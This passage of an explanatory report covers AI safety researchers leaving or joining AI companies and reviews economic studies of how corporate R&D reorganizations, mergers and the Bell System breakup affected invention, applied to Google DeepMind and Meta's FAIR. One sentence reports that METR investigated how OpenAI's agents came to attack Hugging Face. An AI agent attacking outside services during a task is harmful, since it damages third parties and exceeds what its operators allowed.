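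Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month. Bengio was also recruiting, writing that groups like LawZero lack time "and people like you". These groups are competing with much richer startups whose founders don't necessarily share his worries. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Discovery Loop wants to automate AI research, which is close to the self-improvement Bengio fears most.

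People who stay often agree with him about the danger. When Coxon resigned a month earlier, key Anthropic employees publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, the alignment team lead Evan Hubinger, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon thought many former colleagues stayed out of fatalism, assuming the race would happen anyway and concentrating on making their own work as safe as they could.

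Some researchers see advantages in working inside AI companies. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models and the written principles they follow, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Joining the company let him help write principles that he could only have criticized from outside. Korbak and colleagues lost their jobs at OpenAI but still defend safety work there because, they say, the people doing it "see risks before anyone else". They also want those people to cooperate closely with outside experts.

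The disagreement is about what a company does after its safety staff leave. If it carries on at the same speed with fewer people checking its models, their departure makes things worse. Bengio's argument depends on the loss slowing the company down, either directly or by alarming the public and governments. Coxon's resignation gives that argument some support, because his post drew more than 115 million views and, by Antonin's account, lawmakers responded with calls for regulation. After many such resignations, though, each new one would presumably get much less attention.

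Outside evaluators also need contacts inside the companies. When METR, which Benton was about to join, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI.

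## What earlier reorganizations of corporate research did to invention

Nobody can observe what Google's researchers would have done if the company had never merged Brain and DeepMind. Older industries offer better comparisons because hundreds of their companies have moved, merged or split research groups, and economists have followed the inventors for years afterward. Most of their studies measure invention by patents, which matter much more in telephones and drugs than in AI.

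### Who pays for the research

A large company can pay for research from headquarters or let each product division pay for its own. In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) compared the patents of 71 large companies that organized their research in different ways. Patents from companies with centralized research had a larger and broader influence on later inventions. There was weaker evidence that these companies' inventors also drew on a wider range of technologies.

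The usual explanation is that researchers try to please whoever funds them. Headquarters gains from an idea that several divisions can use or that starts a new business, but the head of one division has little reason to pay for an idea that mostly helps other divisions.

Argyres and Silverman compared different companies, so some other feature of the centralized ones might explain the result. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), in *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, looked instead at companies that changed. In surveys from the 1990s, 96 companies had reported how much of their research budget came from headquarters. The researchers compared their patents with those of several hundred similar firms over 20 years, and measured the breadth of a patent's influence as

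G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the share of the patent's later citations that comes from one field of technology. If all the citations come from one field, G is 0. If they come equally from two fields, it is 0.5.

Moving the whole research budget from the divisions to headquarters was associated with a 17.8% rise in G, a measure of how broadly a patent influences different fields. G rose from about 0.49 to 0.58, equivalent to the average patent influencing 2.4 equally important fields instead of two. The rise took three years or more to become clear and leveled off after five or six. Over the same period, more inventors began to patent with colleagues they had never worked with before, which accounted for 13 to 18% of the rise.

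Only seven companies made a large move towards headquarters, and they chose to do it, perhaps because they already wanted broader research. Argyres and colleagues don't claim that the move caused the change.

These results complicate the claim that centralizing research narrows it. "Centralized" here refers to who controls the budget, not how many researchers share a leader or a building. Because Alphabet, rather than a product division, covered its costs, DeepMind was already centralized in this sense when its researchers had the most freedom. The merger with Brain put more people under one leader and also tied their work more closely to one product.

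| Who controls the budget | What the research is mainly for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | The company as a whole, or science | DeepMind before 2023 |
| A product division | That division's products | Divisional labs in the older studies |
| Headquarters | One flagship model | Google DeepMind's Gemini program |

Argyres and colleagues found no clear fall in the breadth of research at companies that moved their research budgets from headquarters to the divisions, although a fall would be expected if product control narrows research. Only nine companies made a large move of this kind, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Old working relationships may also outlast a reorganization, so FAIR's researchers could have kept up broad collaborations for years after Meta grouped them with a product team. If AI labs change at the same speed as these companies did, the effects of Google's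 April 2023 merger would only have started to show clearly in 2026.

Arora, Belenzon and Rios found in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* that centralized research tends to be more scientific and have more technical impact, but that companies with decentralized research had faster sales growth and higher market values. These are only correlations, but an executive who moves researchers closer to products may be making a good business decision even if it's worse for science.

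### Mergers that fell through

Buyers choose which companies to acquire, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. For example, a buyer might pick a firm that has just had its one big idea. In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) therefore compared American firms that completed friendly mergers with firms whose mergers collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash.

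The novelty of the acquired firms' research, measured by how often later patents cited their patents, fell by about 60% relative to firms whose mergers had failed. The fall came from mergers with buyers in other lines of business, and it was larger where the buyer already moved money actively between its divisions. Seru's explanation is that researchers know more about their projects than headquarters does, and competing for funds gives them a reason to make those projects look good. Executives who know this become reluctant to back anything very new.

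Inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went through. Most of the loss came from people who stayed, and the impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half. If AI labs follow the same pattern, most of the harm from a reorganization would occur among researchers who kept their jobs, so famous departures are a poor guide to its extent.

Some of the research may have moved elsewhere. About 40% of the effect came from cases in which the buyer later entered a joint venture or alliance, and buyers' financial performance didn't suffer. Alphabet's investment in Jeff Dean's startup, Discovery Loop, looks like a recent example of a company funding uncertain research outside its own labs.

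Seru had to judge from news articles why each merger had failed, and citations measure influence better than novelty. The study also provides little evidence about the rest of the combined company. Koh, Wang and You (2020) found the same decline in acquired firms, but found that conglomerates get more innovation from their research spending than single-business companies do. The advantage was greater when the conglomerate's businesses used related technologies.

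This is fairly reassuring about the merger of Brain's and DeepMind's language-model teams, which were doing much the same work, but more worrying for researchers who study proteins or robots at a company preoccupied with a general-purpose model.

*Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to have decentralized research budgets, which seems to conflict with Argyres and Silverman's results. The two studies measure different things, since a patent can attract many citations from a single field. The results may also differ because the effect of central control depends on how headquarters uses it. Steady central funding gives a lab room for broad work, while frequently moving money between projects makes them compete with each other. DeepMind once had steady central funding, but Google's leaders now often reallocate compute between projects, which is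 closer to the situation Seru describes.

Integration also affects some researchers much more than others. Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, followed the patents of 3,933 inventors whose pharmaceutical companies had been acquired. Inventors generally became less productive when the buyer integrated their company into its own, as the coordination-autonomy dilemma would predict. The drop was largest for those who had lost the most status and were no longer central among their colleagues. The leading chemist at a small firm may become one of 50 good chemists at the buyer, and colleagues may start taking their problems to someone else.

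Buyers decide which companies to integrate, so the integrated ones may already have differed from the rest. As with papers, a fall in patents at the old company can overstate the loss to the field. Even so, the result suggests looking at who lost standing in an AI merger as well as who changed departments. Dean lost a department in 2023 but became a technical lead of Gemini. FAIR's language researchers lost Llama, the project that had made them important to Meta, even though they kept their lab.

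### Bell Labs after the 1984 break-up

AT&T ran the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research, which produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, and the split took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs but lost the local companies, which had helped to pay for its research. Once the local companies were free to choose their suppliers, they also bought less of AT&T's equipment, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

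On the day of the split, the New York Times warned that Bell Labs might lose research money and turn to short-term product development. This became the usual story of the lab's decline, in which a monopoly had paid for great science and competition ended it.

By contrast, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that Bell's successor companies filed fewer patents than a comparison group but more high-impact ones. Because there was only one Bell System, they built the comparison from companies whose patenting had followed a similar path before 1982, weighted 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. From 1982 to 1990, the successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this group, a difference equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. Compared with a different mix of companies, they filed about 16 more high-impact patents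 a year, an increase of 37%. High-impact patents were those in the top 10% of their field and year by later citations.

Bell Labs didn't run out of money after the break-up of AT&T. A 1989 magazine article put AT&T's research and development budget at about $2 billion at the time of the break-up and $2.7 billion in 1988, an increase of more than 15% after inflation. About a tenth of the lab's budget still went to basic research. Ian Ross, the lab's president, noticed "a greater sense of urgency about implementing technology".

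Watzinger and Schnitzer also credit Bell Labs with work from 1982 to 1990 that earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards. Their list of winners is generous, since it includes Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman, whose best-known work is mostly older. But it also includes Yann LeCun, who joined Bell Labs four years after the break-up and developed image-recognition neural networks there, long before he founded FAIR.

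The evidence about high-impact patents is weaker than it looks. The comparison group for them is mostly General Motors, DuPont and Kodak, which were very different from a telephone company. Before the break-up, about 9.5% of Bell's patents were in the top 10% of their field, so by this measure one of the most productive industrial labs in history was about average. The measure evidently misses much of what made Bell Labs important.

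The data also stop in 1990. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of Lucent in 1996, and Lucent's successor withdrew from basic physics research in 2008. Competition after the break-up didn't quickly ruin Bell Labs, but it may have helped start a decline that took more than a decade to show. By 2008, though, Bell Labs had also been through a second corporate split and the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, which could also explain the decline.

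Other companies more than made up for Bell's lost patents. In the technologies where Bell had been active, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year, or 19% more, than if patenting there had grown only as fast as in similar technologies. They also worked on a wider range of problems. About 63% of the increase came from companies that had patented before, and the rest from possible newcomers.

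The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to the effect on rivals. The break-up gave Bell's rivals a chance to sell to the local telephone companies, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years. When Google breaks up its AlphaFold team or Meta shrinks FAIR, rivals can hire very good people, but they don't gain a new market.

A protected lab can also hold back research that threatens its owner. Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine in 1934. AT&T kept the machine secret, fearing that customers would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded.

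### Companies that did less science but filed more patents

Many other companies moved away from basic research in these years. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) matched 452,297 scientific papers to 4,608 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s went from about 19 papers a year to about 14 over a decade. The number of papers in the most prominent journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least prominent ones hardly changed. Meanwhile, the average number of patents per company roughly doubled.

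A company can publish less without doing less research, as the dispute over Google DeepMind's papers shows. Arora and colleagues used stock prices to investigate this possibility. If research had become more expensive or publishing riskier, a company's existing scientific record would have been harder to replace and so should have become more valuable. Instead, investors valued it less, though they valued patents as much as before. The most likely explanation is that in-house science had become less profitable.

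This evidence is indirect and depends on investors judging research well. It also describes a long trend across industries, not the effect of any one reorganization. But it suggests companies can withdraw from exploratory research for decades without an obvious penalty. Patents in the study relied on science as much as ever, and companies could increasingly get new ideas from universities and startups. AI companies can get ideas this way only when outsiders have enough compute to develop them.

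IBM is an extreme example of the trend. It published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their reward "points" through patents. It also told its research units to become more commercial. Some of the increase in patents therefore reflects the new rewards rather than more invention. IBM also makes up nearly half of the comparison for total patents in the Bell study, so the new rewards may have made Bell's decline in 1989 and 1990 look larger than it was.

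### Longer funding and more room to fail

A company could also leave its labs where they are and change how long it funds people and how it treats failure. Manso's model predicts that these changes affect how much people explore. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) later tested this idea in *Incentives and Creativity*, studying 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, had appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people instead of specific projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first review. The comparison group was almost 400 similarly accomplished scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health, a government agency that expects defined results, reviews work sooner and is less forgiving of failure.

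The charity's scientists published 39% more papers than one would expect from the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They were also more likely to take up new subjects. But they had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. An AI lab that adopted the same approach would probably see some of the failures first, and its leaders would have to tolerate them while a rival released new models.

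The institute chose its scientists carefully and may have spotted promise that their earlier records didn't show. It also funded them generously, so Azoulay and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of patience from the effect of money. Both problems would make patience look more effective than it is. The scientists worked at universities and research institutes, where they could usually keep their jobs if a project failed. A company that reorganizes every few months can't promise that as easily.

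### What carries over to AI labs

Patents are a poor measure of AI research. Google patented the transformer, but its rivals built their businesses on the design anyway, and companies that want to protect a training method now usually keep it secret. We can therefore infer little about AI from the size of the effects in these studies. Some of the findings about people are more likely to apply to AI, such as that inventors who lose their standing become less productive, or that new collaborations take years to form. Both depend on how researchers work together, which probably differs less between industries than patenting does.

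Researchers inside an AI company compete more directly than those in older companies did, because they share a supply of processors that the company can't quickly increase. An experiment on a new idea may therefore delay the next model. Older companies also rationed money, but a division with a research budget could usually equip its own lab. The internal competition that Seru blames for mediocre research should be at least as strong in AI companies, and patient funding there would have to include compute as well as money.

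The biggest difference is that a flagship program combines a central budget with a product goal, a combination that is rare in these studies. In the older companies, headquarters funding was associated with broader research, partly because researchers from separate groups began to work together. A flagship program can also broaden research by bringing language, vision and robotics researchers together around one model. But it gives them a single product to improve, and ideas that can't improve it may lose support.

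Research could then spread to more fields while exploring fewer approaches. Google's AlphaEvolve has produced results in mathematics and computing, but the company has broken up its AlphaFold team. A measure like G might even show an increase in breadth, because people in so many fields use a general-purpose model, but it would not show whether anyone was still looking for an alternative.
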